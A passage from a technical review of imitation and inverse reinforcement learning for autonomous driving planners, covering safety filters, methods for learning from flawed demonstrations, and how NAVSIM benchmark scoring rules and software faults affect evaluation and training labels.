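During training, the car's starting position was also shifted at random, typically by 1.2 m forwards or backwards, so that the planner would learn to recover from errors. If the expert stopped 2 m behind a van, about a third of these shifts would leave a gap of less than 1.5 m, and about one in 20 would put the car inside the van. Matching the expert's drive from these positions is more likely to produce a dangerous demonstration.

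The filtered version also drove closer to the human's trajectory than the unfiltered one (2.29 vs. 2.52). If the filter had mainly replaced human driving with something more cautious, this distance should have increased.

How strongly this supports the explanation depends on which test Motional used in training. The braking test would reject some ordinary human driving. But Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in *TreeIRL*, a paper on a later Motional planner, that DriveIRL's training excluded candidates that collide with the future trajectories of other road users. An expert's own collision-free drive would pass that test, so anything it removed came from projection, shifted starting positions or tracking errors. If training used that test, the experiment is strong evidence for checking projected demonstrations, but it provides almost no evidence about removing bad drivers from a dataset.

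The two papers also leave some doubt about whether the unsafe candidates stayed in the denominator. Phan-Minh and colleagues don't specify which trajectories their sum covers. Tomov and colleagues exclude colliding trajectories only when choosing the demonstration, and they sum over the scores of all the candidates. The unsafe candidates probably stayed in, as in the last row of the van table.

The results fit this reading. In the van example, projecting the recordings reduces the chance of tailgating if C remains a candidate, but increases it if C is deleted. DriveIRL became much safer in tests where the filter apparently wasn't running on the road. This is only indirect evidence, because a network with 88,700 parameters may not behave like a single weight.

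### With the filter on the road

Phan-Minh and colleagues tested the on-road filter separately, in 3,000 other simulated scenarios. Adding it to the planner already trained with filtered demonstrations reduced collisions from 0.3% to 0.1% (from about nine collisions to about three). Approaches to within 1.5 m fell from 1.7% to 0.6%. The comfort score also fell, from 0.830 to 0.815, as did the progress score, from 0.986 to 0.971.

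This effect is smaller than the training filter's, but the network had already learned to avoid most collisions. Phan-Minh and colleagues didn't test the on-road filter with a network trained on unfiltered demonstrations. The on-road filter might have prevented most of those 36 collisions too, so the results don't show that filtering in training matters more.

The road test was too short to give strong evidence that the filter helped. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route, and the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles and had no such takeovers. Even if the filter had no effect, the car would drive 6.9 miles without such a takeover about one time in five.

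Tomov and colleagues later ran a larger test on public roads around Las Vegas. They compared DriveIRL with the filter, DriveIRL without it, a planner based on tree search, and TreeIRL, which combines tree search with a learned scorer. The table gives the average number of miles between events, so higher is better.

| Miles per event | DriveIRL, no filter | DriveIRL, filter | Tree search alone | TreeIRL |
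|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any safety takeover | 1.43 | 6.76 | 7.68 | 17.89 |
| Takeover for a vehicle ahead | 2.57 | 87.9 | 57.9 | None in 268.4 |
| Takeover for a car cutting in | 5.36 | 43.95 | None in 115.8 | None in 268.4 |
| Takeover at a traffic light | 8.04 | 12.56 | 19.3 | 67.10 |
| Car driving too slowly | 5.85 | 2.84 | None in 115.8 | 134.2 |
| Discomfort | 1.74 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 2.42 |

The filter cut takeovers from 45 in 64 miles to 13 in 88 miles. Nearly all of the improvement came when there was a vehicle ahead or a car cutting in, the situations the filter checks. Takeovers at traffic lights only fell from eight to seven.

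But with the filter, the car drove too slowly about twice as often, and the test team reported more discomfort. Tomov and colleagues attribute this to the trajectory generator, which may not produce enough good alternatives to the dangerous candidates the filter removes. Sometimes the filter may remove every candidate.

These counts are partly subjective. Tomov and colleagues re-simulated the takeovers and found that a substantial number would not have ended in a collision. The instrument readings for comfort were also mixed, with fewer brake taps per mile in the filtered car but more mild uncomfortable braking. Takeovers cause sudden braking, which probably makes the unfiltered planner look less comfortable than it was.

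In 134 difficult simulated cut-ins, the filter reduced the collision rate from 34% to 16% and the comfort score from 0.86 to 0.75. It also reduced the average distance between the car and the human's trajectory from 5.50 to 3.30 m. In these scenes, the learned cost was apparently too favorable to some candidate trajectories that an expert would have avoided, and a hand-written rule imitated the expert better.

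### Dividing safety between the filter and the cost

Motional's patent application, *Safety Filter for Machine Learning Planners* (2023), argues against relying on a learned planner alone, because such planners often have too little training data, training time or capacity to choose a safe trajectory every time. A filter can enforce rules that engineers already know, and it leaves fewer trajectories to score.

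In dense traffic, however, the filter may override the planner's learned preferences. When the car and the van ahead hold the same speed, DriveIRL's test requires a gap of about 2.1 seconds at 10 m/s and 1.9 seconds at 5 m/s, but the experts sometimes followed at less than 1.7 seconds. At that gap the filtered planner has to slow down regardless of what it has learned from the experts, so the engineers' assumed braking rates determine the following distance. This may explain some of the slow driving in the road test, because other cars can keep moving into the space.

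TreeIRL instead uses a hand-written cost to search for promising trajectories. The cost includes weights of 10 on collisions and on keeping clear of the car ahead, 0.2 on acceleration and 0.05 on jerk. TreeIRL then passes 100 trajectories to a scorer trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving. Tomov and colleagues describe the search as handling safety and the scorer as handling comfort.

The results don't cleanly separate safety from smoothness. Adding the scorer to the search more than doubled the distance between safety takeovers, from 7.68 to 17.89 miles. This may partly be because safety drivers take over when braking feels late or abrupt, so a smoother choice can prevent a takeover without preventing a crash. The hand-written search also depends on weights that someone had to choose.

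Another option is to learn the safety limits from demonstrations too, but separately from the rest of the cost. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that learned rewards transfer efficiently to new tasks only if the method treats safety explicitly, although a reward can include safety by penalising unsafe behaviour. *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene* (2024) applies a similar idea to driving. It keeps the maximum-entropy approach but splits each trajectory's score into a reward part and a constraint part, so that engineers can see which part led the planner to reject a trajectory.

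Learned limits can also fail to transfer to new conditions. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods approximate the set of situations from which a failure, such as a collision, is unavoidable, rather than the smaller set of failures themselves. The larger set depends on what the vehicle can do, including how hard it can brake. A car travelling at 15 m/s towards a wall can stop from 19 m away if it brakes at 6 m/s², but needs 37.5 m if it can manage only 3 m/s² on a wet road. A limit learned from drivers on dry roads would therefore let the car get too close in the rain. DriveIRL's filter also depends on the car's braking ability, but an engineer can change the filter's braking rate directly.

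Motional also explicitly includes safety when training its planner's ranking model. Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, describes training the model on a combined objective of safety, comfort and similarity to human driving, then training it further with explicit rewards for safety, comfort and obeying traffic rules. Recorded drives alone therefore no longer determine how much risk is worth taking to save time, and engineers have to decide how much weight to give similarity to human driving relative to the other goals.

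## Using imperfect demonstrations instead of discarding them

Deleting a flawed drive discards both what the driver did well and the evidence of what went wrong. Some learning methods keep such drives and use extra information, such as who was driving or which drives failed, to limit the harm. These methods are in the minority. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis report in their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) that most methods aim to match the expert, and only some adjust the expert's influence according to how reliable the data seem.

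### Failed drives as negative examples

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) extends maximum-entropy IRL to learn from failures as well as successes. The paper mentions driving as a suitable task, because people learn it by trial and error and an observer can easily label each attempt.

The learned behaviour must still match the average features of the successes. The failures add an extra price to each feature:

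extra price = (feature's average in the failures − average the model predicts) / λ

The model's average is taken over the situations in which the failed demonstrations began. A smaller λ gives the failures more influence. Training starts with a large λ and gradually lowers it, because the weights can otherwise swing back and forth.

Most failed drives are wrong in only some respects, and the formula allows for this. If tailgaters keep to their lane as well as the model does, the penalty for straying from the lane doesn't change. If their gap feature averages 0.37 and the model's averages 0.05, then with λ = 0.2 the penalty for closeness rises by 1.6 per unit.

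However, matching the successes takes priority, which limits what a developer can learn from the failures. Suppose the developer labels the ten tailgaters behind the van as failures and the other 90 drivers as successes. The weight on risk is 0.961, the same as when the developer deleted the ten recordings but kept tailgating as a candidate. Matching the successes' average risk already fixes this weight, so any weight that the failures add reduces the successes' contribution by the same amount.

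Failed drives have a lasting effect only on the cost function weights that successful drives don't determine. For example, if no successful drive involved a cyclist, any weight on passing cyclists closely would fit those drives equally well. A few failed drives that passed cyclists closely would make that weight positive.

Shiarlis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. With demonstrations from only five starting situations, ordinary IRL learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle, while the new method learned a low reward there. The new method still performed better when the successful demonstrations covered 2,000 starting situations and the failed ones still covered five. But the comparison stopped after 60 rounds of training, so part of the advantage may reflect faster learning rather than a better final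 result.

They also recorded an expert steering a real telepresence robot around a person 47 times. For safety, they staged the 59 failures in a simulator, driving the robot into people or following them around. Nobody knew the true reward, so the researchers fitted one reward to the successes and another to the failures, then tested the methods on new demonstrations generated from both rewards. The new method again did better than ordinary IRL, but the researchers did not use its learned reward to drive a robot.

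The best share of failures among the demonstrations may be small. Lee, Choi and Oh tested several shares in *Inverse Optimal Control from Demonstrations with Mixed Qualities* (2020). Their method learns the value of each situation and uses it to predict the best control input. Training moves the prediction towards what good demonstrators did, and adds a penalty if the prediction is within a set distance of what a bad demonstrator did in the same situation.

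Lee and colleagues made bad demonstrations on a simulated pendulum by reversing the best control input. Training needed the fewest examples to reach expert performance when 5% of them were bad. On two simulated walking robots, using 30% bad demonstrations gave worse results than using none. They think this happened because the bad demonstrations replaced too many good ones. The result therefore doesn't show that adding bad demonstrations does harm when good ones are plentiful.

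For the walking robots, the bad examples were the last five steps before a fall. The same rule would work badly for cars, because in the last half-second before a collision the driver is often braking hard, which is correct by then. The mistake came earlier. Labeling whole drives avoids this problem, but someone has to decide what counts as failure. A driver who tailgates for an hour without a crash could easily be labeled a success.

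### Estimating each driver's skill

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, need no labels for good and bad driving, but they do need to know who produced each demonstration. Their method, IRLEED, assumes that all demonstrators share one true reward and that each of them departs from it in two ways. In terms of costs, and where actions have predictable results, driver i chooses a trajectory with probability

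Pᵢ(τ) ∝ exp(−βᵢ (w + bᵢ)·f(τ))

The weights w are the same for all drivers. The bias bᵢ is driver i's deviation from them, and the precision βᵢ is the rationality parameter from the Boltzmann model, now with a separate value for each driver. Training fits all three together, and drivers with higher precision have more influence on the shared weights.

Imprecision and bias affect the inferred weights differently. Suppose one driver's recordings imply a weight of 2 on speed and 4 on closeness, and another's imply 1 and 2. The ratio is the same, so the model can treat the second driver as half as precise, with no bias relative to the first. A third driver with weights of 2 and 1 makes a different trade-off. A difference in precision can't explain this, so the third driver must be biased relative to the others.

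We can't tell from the recordings which drivers are biased. The formula uses only the sum w + bᵢ, so adding any amount to the shared weights w and subtracting the same amount from every driver's bias bᵢ leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the extreme case, the shared weights could all be zero, and each driver's bias would be their entire cost function. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the solution isn't unique and that they can't guarantee recovering the true reward.

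The larger experiments penalise large biases, so the split between the shared weight and each driver's bias rests on an assumption that biases are small. Suppose three equally precise drivers have closeness weights of 4, 4 and 1, and the penalty is on squared biases. The method then sets the shared weight to the average, 3, and the biases to +1, +1 and −2. If the right shared weight was 4, the method has correctly identified the third driver as the most biased but has still moved the shared weight towards that driver's. If all three drivers tailgate and have a weight of 1, the method sets the shared weight to 1 and finds no bias.

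The method also can't distinguish a mistake from a legitimate preference. A driver who brakes early because a passenger gets carsick may have the same bias as one who misjudges the car's brakes. Beliaev and Pedarsani call every such deviation an inaccuracy, the kind of judgement Koev objected to.

In a simulated grid world with five demonstrators, IRLEED's policies scored 30.3% higher on average than those from maximum-entropy IRL. The advantage was clearest when demonstrators acted consistently on a wrong reward. But the simulation drew each bias at random from a distribution centred on zero, so the biases tended to cancel. They wouldn't cancel among real drivers who all follow too closely.

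In a simulated moon-landing game, consistent but biased demonstrators averaged 57% of the best demonstrator's score. IQ-Learn, the method Koev's thesis builds on, reached 94% from their demonstrations, and IRLEED reached 130%. When all the demonstrations were good, modelling bias and precision brought no clear benefit.

Beliaev and Pedarsani also combined recordings of human players with those of a trained computer player for two Atari games:

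| Training data | Space Invaders, IQ-Learn | Space Invaders, IRLEED | Qbert, IQ-Learn | Qbert, IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer player | 754 | 768 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Human players | 179 | 123 | 809 | 1,087 |
| Both | 755 | 910 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

Adding the human data helped IRLEED and made almost no difference to IQ-Learn. The humans' recorded games had higher average scores than the computer's, but they were hard to learn from because their colours and timing differed from those in the simulator. So the experiment is better evidence that IRLEED can handle mismatched sources than that it can detect poor skill. That could still be useful to a developer whose recordings come from several kinds of car.

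On a simulated hopping robot, the researchers mixed demonstrations from a good, a mediocre and a very poor controller. IRLEED did better than IQ-Learn on the mixture, but both methods did better with the good demonstrations alone. If a developer can tell which recordings are good, discarding the rest may therefore work better than modelling their flaws.

### Beyond the best demonstration

People who can't drive perfectly may still be able to say which of two drives was better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced a method called T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. In terms of costs, it models the probability that drive a ranks above drive b as

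P(a above b) = exp(−c(a)) / (exp(−c(a)) + exp(−c(b)))

Training fits the cost function that makes the given rankings most probable. None of the demonstrations has to be good, because the method learns from how the better drives differ from the worse ones. If drives with gaps of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 seconds are ranked from worst to best, a cost that falls as the gap grows fits that order. A planner using that cost can leave more room than any of the drivers did.

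The ranking doesn't show where the improvement stops. The same cost function would give a ten-second gap a lower cost than a two-second one unless the ranked drives included some that followed too far behind. T-REX therefore assumes that the trend among the drives continues beyond the best one, instead of assuming that the drives were near-optimal.

Computer players trained with T-REX beat their demonstrators at Atari games, and the method tolerated modest errors in the rankings. It could also rank a learner's attempts by the order in which they were produced, assuming later ones were better. A 2020 successor, D-REX, generates ranked demonstrations automatically. Beliaev and Pedarsani count D-REX among the methods that need explicit knowledge of how the environment responds to actions.

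### Good enough for the person who drove

Extrapolation can go wrong when a method improves one feature at the expense of the others. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a task where a cart balances a pole. T-REX kept the pole almost perfectly upright but moved the cart back and forth far more than the demonstrators had.

Their own method starts from the idea that people often settle for behaviour that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. A demonstration shows that its cost was below the demonstrator's threshold for acceptable behaviour. Neither the threshold nor the demonstrator's weights are known, but any trajectory that is at least as good in every feature must also be acceptable. If fₖ(τ) ≤ fₖ(τ*) for every feature k, and no weight is negative, then

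w·f(τ) ≤ w·f(τ*)

Training minimises a measure of how far the learned behaviour falls short of this, called subdominance:

Σₖ [αₖ(fₖ(τ) − fₖ(τ*)) + 1]₊

The brackets with the plus sign turn negative values into zero, so a feature adds nothing once the learned trajectory outperforms the demonstration on it by a margin of 1/αₖ. A demonstration that is worse than the learned trajectory by this margin on every feature therefore has no further influence on training.

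This works well for clumsy driving but less well for a risky choice that has a benefit. In the van example, closing up behind it gives a speed feature of 0.20 and a gap feature of 0.37, while staying back gives 0.30 and 0.02. To be sure of satisfying both drivers, a planner would need at most 0.20 on speed and 0.02 on the gap, which is impossible without overtaking. The tailgater's demonstration still sets the speed target, so the planner has to compromise between speed and gap.

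*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* also includes a guarantee for demonstrations outside the training set. Suppose there are N independent demonstrations, and S of them are ones that the learned behaviour fails to beat by the full margin in at least one feature. On average, the behaviour is then acceptable for a share of new demonstrations from the same population of at least

γ = 1 − S/N

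If 30 of 100 demonstrations fail this test, the share is 70%. The proof also requires that training find the best solution and that the achievable combinations of features meet certain conditions. It shows only that the person who gave the demonstration would accept the result, and a driver who habitually tailgates may accept a lot of tailgating.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations for each. A partly trained computer controller produced the demonstrations, and for one task the researchers also collected some from non-experts. The table shows average scores, where higher is better. The satisficing scores are for the version that learns by interacting with the simulator.

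| Task | Demonstrations | T-REX | T-REX with hand-picked features | Satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 116 | 199 | 199 | 198 |
| Moon landing | 113 | −171 | 195 | 268 |
| Hopping robot | 858 | 1,335 | 2,657 | 1,470 |
| Running robot | 686 | 1,017 | 1,535 | 1,591 |
| Walking robot | 891 | 20 | 90 | 1,688 |
| Moon landing, human players | 173 | −569 | −310 | 193 |

The satisficing method beat the demonstrators' average in every row. T-REX had the best result on the hopping robot but some of the worst results elsewhere, which fits the idea that extrapolation is risky. The satisficing method's improvement was small on the human data, which are the closest to a driving application. Two other versions of the method, which compare short pieces of each demonstration, scored only 6 and −76 on the same data.

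### Cheaper paths that nobody took

A learner can also infer safety rules from what drivers avoid. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that the learner is given the cost function and a model of how the vehicle moves, and must infer where the vehicle may not go. If a skilled driver takes a 40-metre path when a 30-metre path was physically possible, the shorter path probably crosses a forbidden area.

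The method divides the space into cells and marks each as safe or unsafe. Every cell on a demonstrated path must be marked safe. It then samples lower-cost paths between the same start and goal, and at least one cell on each must be marked unsafe. An optimiser searches for maps of safe and unsafe cells that satisfy all these conditions.

A five-by-five grid has 2²⁵ possible maps, or about 34 million. Chou and colleagues narrowed these to 256 using only the fact that the paths in four demonstrations were safe. Adding the lower-cost paths cut this to three. No further demonstration could have separated those three, because no task had a lower-cost path that crossed only one of the two cells in doubt.

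The method can identify only the outer edge of a forbidden region with certainty. Any path that goes further in must first cross the edge, which is enough to make it unsafe, so it can't show whether the inner cells are also forbidden. This matters little for a solid obstacle, because a planner kept from crossing the edge can't reach the middle.

Of all the methods here, this one relies most on near-optimality. If a driver took the long way round by mistake, the learner would conclude that the short way was forbidden. Chou and colleagues allow for a demonstration that costs up to a fraction δ more than the best safe path, in which case a cheaper path is certain to be unsafe only if

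c(τ) < c(τ*) / (1 + δ)

If a demonstration has a cost of 12 and δ is 0.1, the limit is 10.9. If the best safe path has a cost of 8, the method will label safe paths with costs between 8 and 10.9 as unsafe. A larger δ avoids this error, but then fewer paths count as evidence.

They also tried the method on people steering a car around a box and between trees in a driving simulator. They treated a path as certainly unsafe if its cost was at least 10% lower than the human's, and the assumed probability that a path was unsafe fell to zero as its cost approached the human's. The learned map had the highest error of all their experiments, which they had expected because the demonstrations were imperfect.

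### Limits from a real motorway

Rezaee and Yadmellat learned their limits from the NGSIM motorway recordings. They built on a related method by Scobee and Sastry, which repeatedly forbids the choice a planner makes most often among those the experts never made. Rezaee and Yadmellat also formally assume that the expert optimises a known reward, but in practice they soften this by forbidding a higher-reward choice only if it also looks unlike what human drivers did. To measure this, they trained a neural network to compress and rebuild pictures of the traffic around a car. The network rebuilds familiar scenes well, so a large error suggests an unusual one. In one artificial scene with another vehicle much too close, the network left that vehicle out of its reconstruction.

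The planner considers 91 candidate trajectories, which combine seven sideways positions with 13 speeds. It discards those that the learned constraint forbids, then picks the one with the lowest cost from the rest. The cost function is deliberately simple, covering only jerk, closeness to the speed limit and position in the lane, so that engineers can adjust it without retraining.

The planner's 0.5% collision rate is good evidence that the learned constraint captures something useful, but it is still far too high for safe driving. One plan in 200 ended in a collision, whereas at the human crash rate in the cities where Waymo operates, about one trajectory in seven million ends in a reported crash. The comparison is rough because the test checked a single plan against cars that followed their recorded paths, while a real planner would replan several times a second and other drivers would react.

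Rezaee and Yadmellat attribute the 1.6% of cases with no permitted trajectory to rather restrictive constraints. A car on the road would need a fallback for those cases, such as gentle braking.

A few tailgaters in the data shift an average when a cost is learned by maximum-entropy fitting, whereas this method treats everything the recorded drivers did as allowed. Its cost function does not penalize following closely, so when traffic is moving below the speed limit, the planner can reduce its cost by closing the gap to the car ahead until it reaches the constraint. That constraint depends on the closest following distance the network accepts as normal, so the boldest drivers on a congested motorway may influence it more than typical drivers do.

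### Mixtures of safe drivers

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement that the cost function be known. In its method, CoCoRL, demonstrators may have different goals and pursue them poorly, but they must all respect the same safety limits. Someone who dawdles to the shops and someone who hurries to work can both provide valid demonstrations.

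A demonstration here means a whole way of driving, described by its average features f. A safety limit has the form v·f ≤ L, where neither v nor L is known. Suppose two drivers both respect it. If a planner drives like the first on a share p of its trips and like the second on the rest, its average features are a mixture of theirs, and

v·(p f₁ + (1 − p) f₂) = p(v·f₁) + (1 − p)(v·f₂) ≤ pL + (1 − p)L = L

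So the mixture is safe too, whatever v and L are. The same argument works for any number of drivers and limits. CoCoRL finds the smallest convex shape that contains all the demonstrators' average features. The planner can then optimise any new goal, as long as the planner's own average features stay inside that shape. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

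A mixture in this sense alternates between whole drives, so the guarantee doesn't cover a path made by averaging drivers' positions. The guarantee also holds only on average. If a feature counts crashes, the expected number stays within the limit, but a particular trip could still involve a crash.

The demonstrators don't have to drive well for the planner to be safe, but they do for it to be useful. If every demonstrator is timid, the shape is small and the planner has to drive timidly too. To prove that the planner eventually becomes as good as the true limits allow, Lindner and colleagues assume that the demonstrators were exactly optimal or Boltzmann-rational within those limits.

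One unsafe demonstrator is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose the true limit on the average gap feature is 0.25 and the safe drivers range from 0.10 to 0.20. Adding a tailgater at 0.40 extends the shape to 0.40. A mixture of the tailgater and a driver at 0.20 exceeds the limit once the tailgater's share passes a quarter. If the planner's goal rewards speed, the planner may well choose the corner the tailgater added.

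One such driver among 200 would raise the average gap feature by only about 0.001, so a maximum-entropy fit would hardly change, but in CoCoRL the same driver doubles the permitted maximum. More data makes this worse because a larger set is more likely to include an unsafe driver. If 1% of drivers are unsafe, a set of 200 contains at least one 87% of the time. Lindner and colleagues name the need for safe demonstrations as a main limitation, so a developer would have to filter the demonstrations before applying CoCoRL.

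In tests at a simulated four-way junction with computer-generated demonstrations, CoCoRL stayed safe throughout and drove well once it had about 200 demonstrations. When its optimiser found no permitted solution, the car stood still before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward. IRL usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and came too close to other cars.

IRL broke the limits more often when the researchers applied the penalties it had learned from left and right turns to driving straight on. They suggest that the penalties were the wrong size for the new goal. A penalty for closeness that makes an unhurried driver keep their distance may be too small when there is more time to gain, whereas a limit stays the same.

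### What takes the place of near-optimality

These methods rely less on good driving and more on things such as the person who labels the drives or the features the engineer chose.

| Method | Extra information | Main assumption about the drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Shiarlis and colleagues | Which drives failed | The successes are worth matching on average |
| Beliaev and Pedarsani | Who drove | Biases are small and centre on the right cost |
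| T-REX | A ranking of drives | What separates better from worse drives also leads beyond the best |
| Shah and colleagues | Features for which less is never worse | Each driver found their own drive acceptable |
| Chou and colleagues | The cost function and vehicle dynamics | They were safe and close to the cheapest safe option |
| Rezaee and Yadmellat | The cost function | Everything they did is allowed |
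| Lindner and colleagues | Features in which the limits are linear | Every driver was safe on average |

Of these experiments, only Rezaee and Yadmellat's used recordings of real traffic. Chou and colleagues had people steer in a driving simulator, and the CoCoRL results come entirely from simulated driving and grid worlds. The evidence for learning from failures, estimating skill, ranking and satisficing comes from games and robots, mostly simulated. Unlike recorded traffic, those tasks usually have a known score, so researchers can show that a method surpassed its demonstrators.

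The type of recording also limits the choice of method. NGSIM's cameras follow each car along one stretch of motorway, which gives too little data to estimate that driver's personal bias in several features. A developer that records its own staff for months knows who drove and has enough data on each driver. But staff with the same training and company rules probably share many habits, and IRLEED would treat any habit they all share as part of the true cost.

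## When the recorded drive is the standard of judgement

Recorded traffic comes without a score, so researchers who test a planner on it have to decide what counts as good. The traditional measure is distance from the human's trajectory. Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLOVER* that a trajectory close to the recording may still hit something, and that a good one may be further away. Two newer benchmarks avoid this measure but differ in how they treat a recorded drive that breaks a rule. NAVSIM does not penalise the planner on any test that the human failed. Waymo's benchmark for rare situations sets the recorded drive aside and uses people's ratings of other trajectories.

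### A score without the human in it

In NAVSIM's first version, which *NAVSIM* (2024) describes, the planner receives the recorded sensor data once and commits to a four-second trajectory. The other road users then repeat their recorded movements, whatever the planner does. Each test gives a number from 0 to 1, and the score is

no collision × on the road × (5·progress + 5·time to collision + 2·comfort) / 12

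Hitting another road user or leaving the road makes the whole score zero. Progress is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover in the same scene.

The human's trajectory doesn't appear in the formula, so the benchmark can score it like any other. *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists the human's results on the test scenes as 87.5% for progress and at least 99.9% for everything else. The weighted average is then (5 × 0.875 + 5 + 2) / 12 ≈ 0.948, the 94.8 points mentioned earlier. In the training scenes, Rao and colleagues found 45,413 recorded drives that scored below 95, and all but 160 lost points only on progress. In 61% of scenes, their collection of alternatives contained a trajectory that scored higher than the human's.

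Those alternatives may not have been better driving. The rule-based planner that sets the standard for progress has the exact position of every object, while a person may slow down because a parked van hides the pavement. The formula counts that caution as lost progress. Ang and colleagues' planner scored 94.5 points, close to the human's score, so comparing planners now depends partly on what the last few points measure.

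### Removing the scenes the human failed

The recorded drive does affect which scenes the benchmark contains. NAVSIM's developers removed every scene in which the human scored below 0.8, to ensure that an acceptable solution existed and to exclude annotation errors such as misplaced vehicles. They also removed scenes as too easy if a car holding its speed and direction scored above 0.8. Together, the two steps cut the constant-speed car's average from 79 to 22 points and raised the human's from 91 to 95, so part of the human's high score comes from the selection of scenes.

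Under the formula, a driver scored below 0.8 by colliding, leaving the road or failing the time-to-collision test. Failing that test limits the score to 7/12, or 0.58. A driver who passed everything else could cover as little as 52% of the reference distance and still reach 0.8. A driver who failed the comfort test needed at least 92%, which is more than the average human managed, so someone who braked hard for a good reason could easily miss the threshold.

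The screening is a demonstration filter for a planner trained on these scenes. Like a gap threshold, it can remove good driving in unusual situations, such as leaving the road for a good reason.

The screening doesn't seem to have worked exactly as described. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, rescored all 103,288 recorded drives in the training set and found 34 below the threshold, even under the most lenient reading of the formula. Twenty of the 34 contained a collision scored as the recorded car's fault. Like the apparent collisions in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, these collisions are almost certainly annotation errors.

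### Excusing the planner

NAVSIM's second version has more tests. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) multiply the scores from four of them: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. They then multiply the result by a weighted average of five others. Progress and time to collision have a weight of 5 each, while lane keeping, comfort and consistency between successive plans have 2 each.

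The new tests would penalise some sensible driving. If a lorry is blocking the lane, the only way past may be to enter the opposite lane for a moment, which fails the direction test. Cao and colleagues therefore added an excuse rule. For each test,

counted score = 1 if the human scored 0, otherwise the planner's own score

They give two reasons for the rule. The context may have justified the human's violation, as with the lorry, or the labels may be wrong and there was no violation. In either case, penalising a planner for failing the same test would be unfair.

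The rule checks whether the human failed the test, but not whether the planner made a similar move. If the human crossed the line to get round the lorry, a planner that drifts into the opposite lane for no reason also passes the direction test, although a head-on collision would still count against it. If the human ran a red light, a planner that stops and one that drives through can get the same score. Mobileye's objection about common but incorrect driving applies here in a milder form, since the benchmark stops penalising planners for the human's mistake but doesn't require them to repeat it.

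Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could hide important failures because human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety". They suggest refining the rule.

Scores computed with the rule aren't comparable to scores computed without it. Scores from before and after a correction to the rule's code aren't comparable either, and *DriveFuture* (2026) marks the pre-correction scores with an asterisk.

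### When the scoring software fails the human

The software can also cause the human drive to score zero. Before scoring a trajectory, NAVSIM reconstructs the car's speeds and simulates how it would follow the path. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, where one combination of software versions and hardware made this calculation unstable and sent cars kilometres off the road. The simulated human ended up a median of 7.2 km from the recorded path.

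A faulty calculation made the human drive fail the road, direction and lane tests in nearly every scene. The excuse rule passes a planner on any test the human failed, so every planner passed these tests in those scenes. Wei and colleagues included a deliberately useless planner that drives straight ahead and receives no information about other road users. Over 12,146 test scenes, it scored 79.6 points, compared with 74.0 for the human drive and 67.1 for a strong rule-based planner. When they bypassed the faulty calculation, the human drive scored 88.9 and the useless planner scored 13.3.

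The instability was the direct cause. On a smaller set of 450 scenes, replacing only the faulty step put the planners that ignore traffic back in last place, even with the excuse rule still on. But without the rule, other planners would not have received credit when the human's drive failed in simulation. Wei and colleagues recommend that researchers report their software versions and how often the rule changed a result, and include a planner that ignores traffic as a check.

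### One human failure, 16,384 passing labels

The excuse rule has a larger effect when developers use the benchmark's scores as training labels. GTRS-Dense, a planner whose code and weights are public, chooses from a fixed set of 16,384 candidate trajectories. Its neural network learns to predict how each one would do on NAVSIM's tests. The program that produced the training labels applies the excuse rule, so if the human failed a test in a scene, the program marked all 16,384 candidates as passing that test.

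Guo and colleagues measured how often this happened by rerunning the program without the rule. The human failed at least one test in 12,576 of the 103,288 scenes (12.2%). In some of these, every candidate also failed, so the labels didn't distinguish between candidates on that test even without the rule. But in 11,237 scenes (10.9%), the rule erased a distinction that the training would have used.

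| Test | Scenes where the human failed | Scenes where the rule erased a distinction | Median number of candidates that had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9,982 | 9,831 | 14,391 |
| Traffic lights | 2,156 | 1,099 | 16,380 |
| Driving direction | 876 | 490 | 16,317 |
| Time to collision | 18 | 9 | 16,384 |
| Collision | 10 | 5 | 16,384 |

Lane keeping and traffic lights dominate partly because the earlier screening didn't include them, so a driver could fail both and still score above 0.8 on the old formula.

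The lane-keeping test is strict, failing any trajectory that stays more than half a metre from the centre of the route for about two seconds outside a junction. In nearly a third of the scenes where the rule erased a lane-keeping distinction, the human never strayed more than a metre, which could reflect an inaccurate map or a driver keeping slightly to one side. In about 41% of all the scenes where the rule had this effect, the human strayed more than 1.75 m, roughly half the width of a lane, which looks more like a deliberate manoeuvre.

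The rule was meant to allow for swerves round obstacles, but most of the candidates it excused did something quite different from the human. At their furthest point they were a median of 6.1 m from the centre of the route, compared with 1.4 m for the human. Only 9% stayed within half a metre of the human's path. Even when Guo and colleagues measured lane keeping from that path, 64% failed.

The other tests limit the harm from the rule, because 82% of the excused candidates had also failed at least one of them, usually by leaving the road. Overall, the rule changed only 1.4% of the labels used in training. The instability that Wei and colleagues describe wasn't responsible either, since no simulated human in these scenes moved more than 5.53 m from its intended trajectory.

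### What the planner failed to learn
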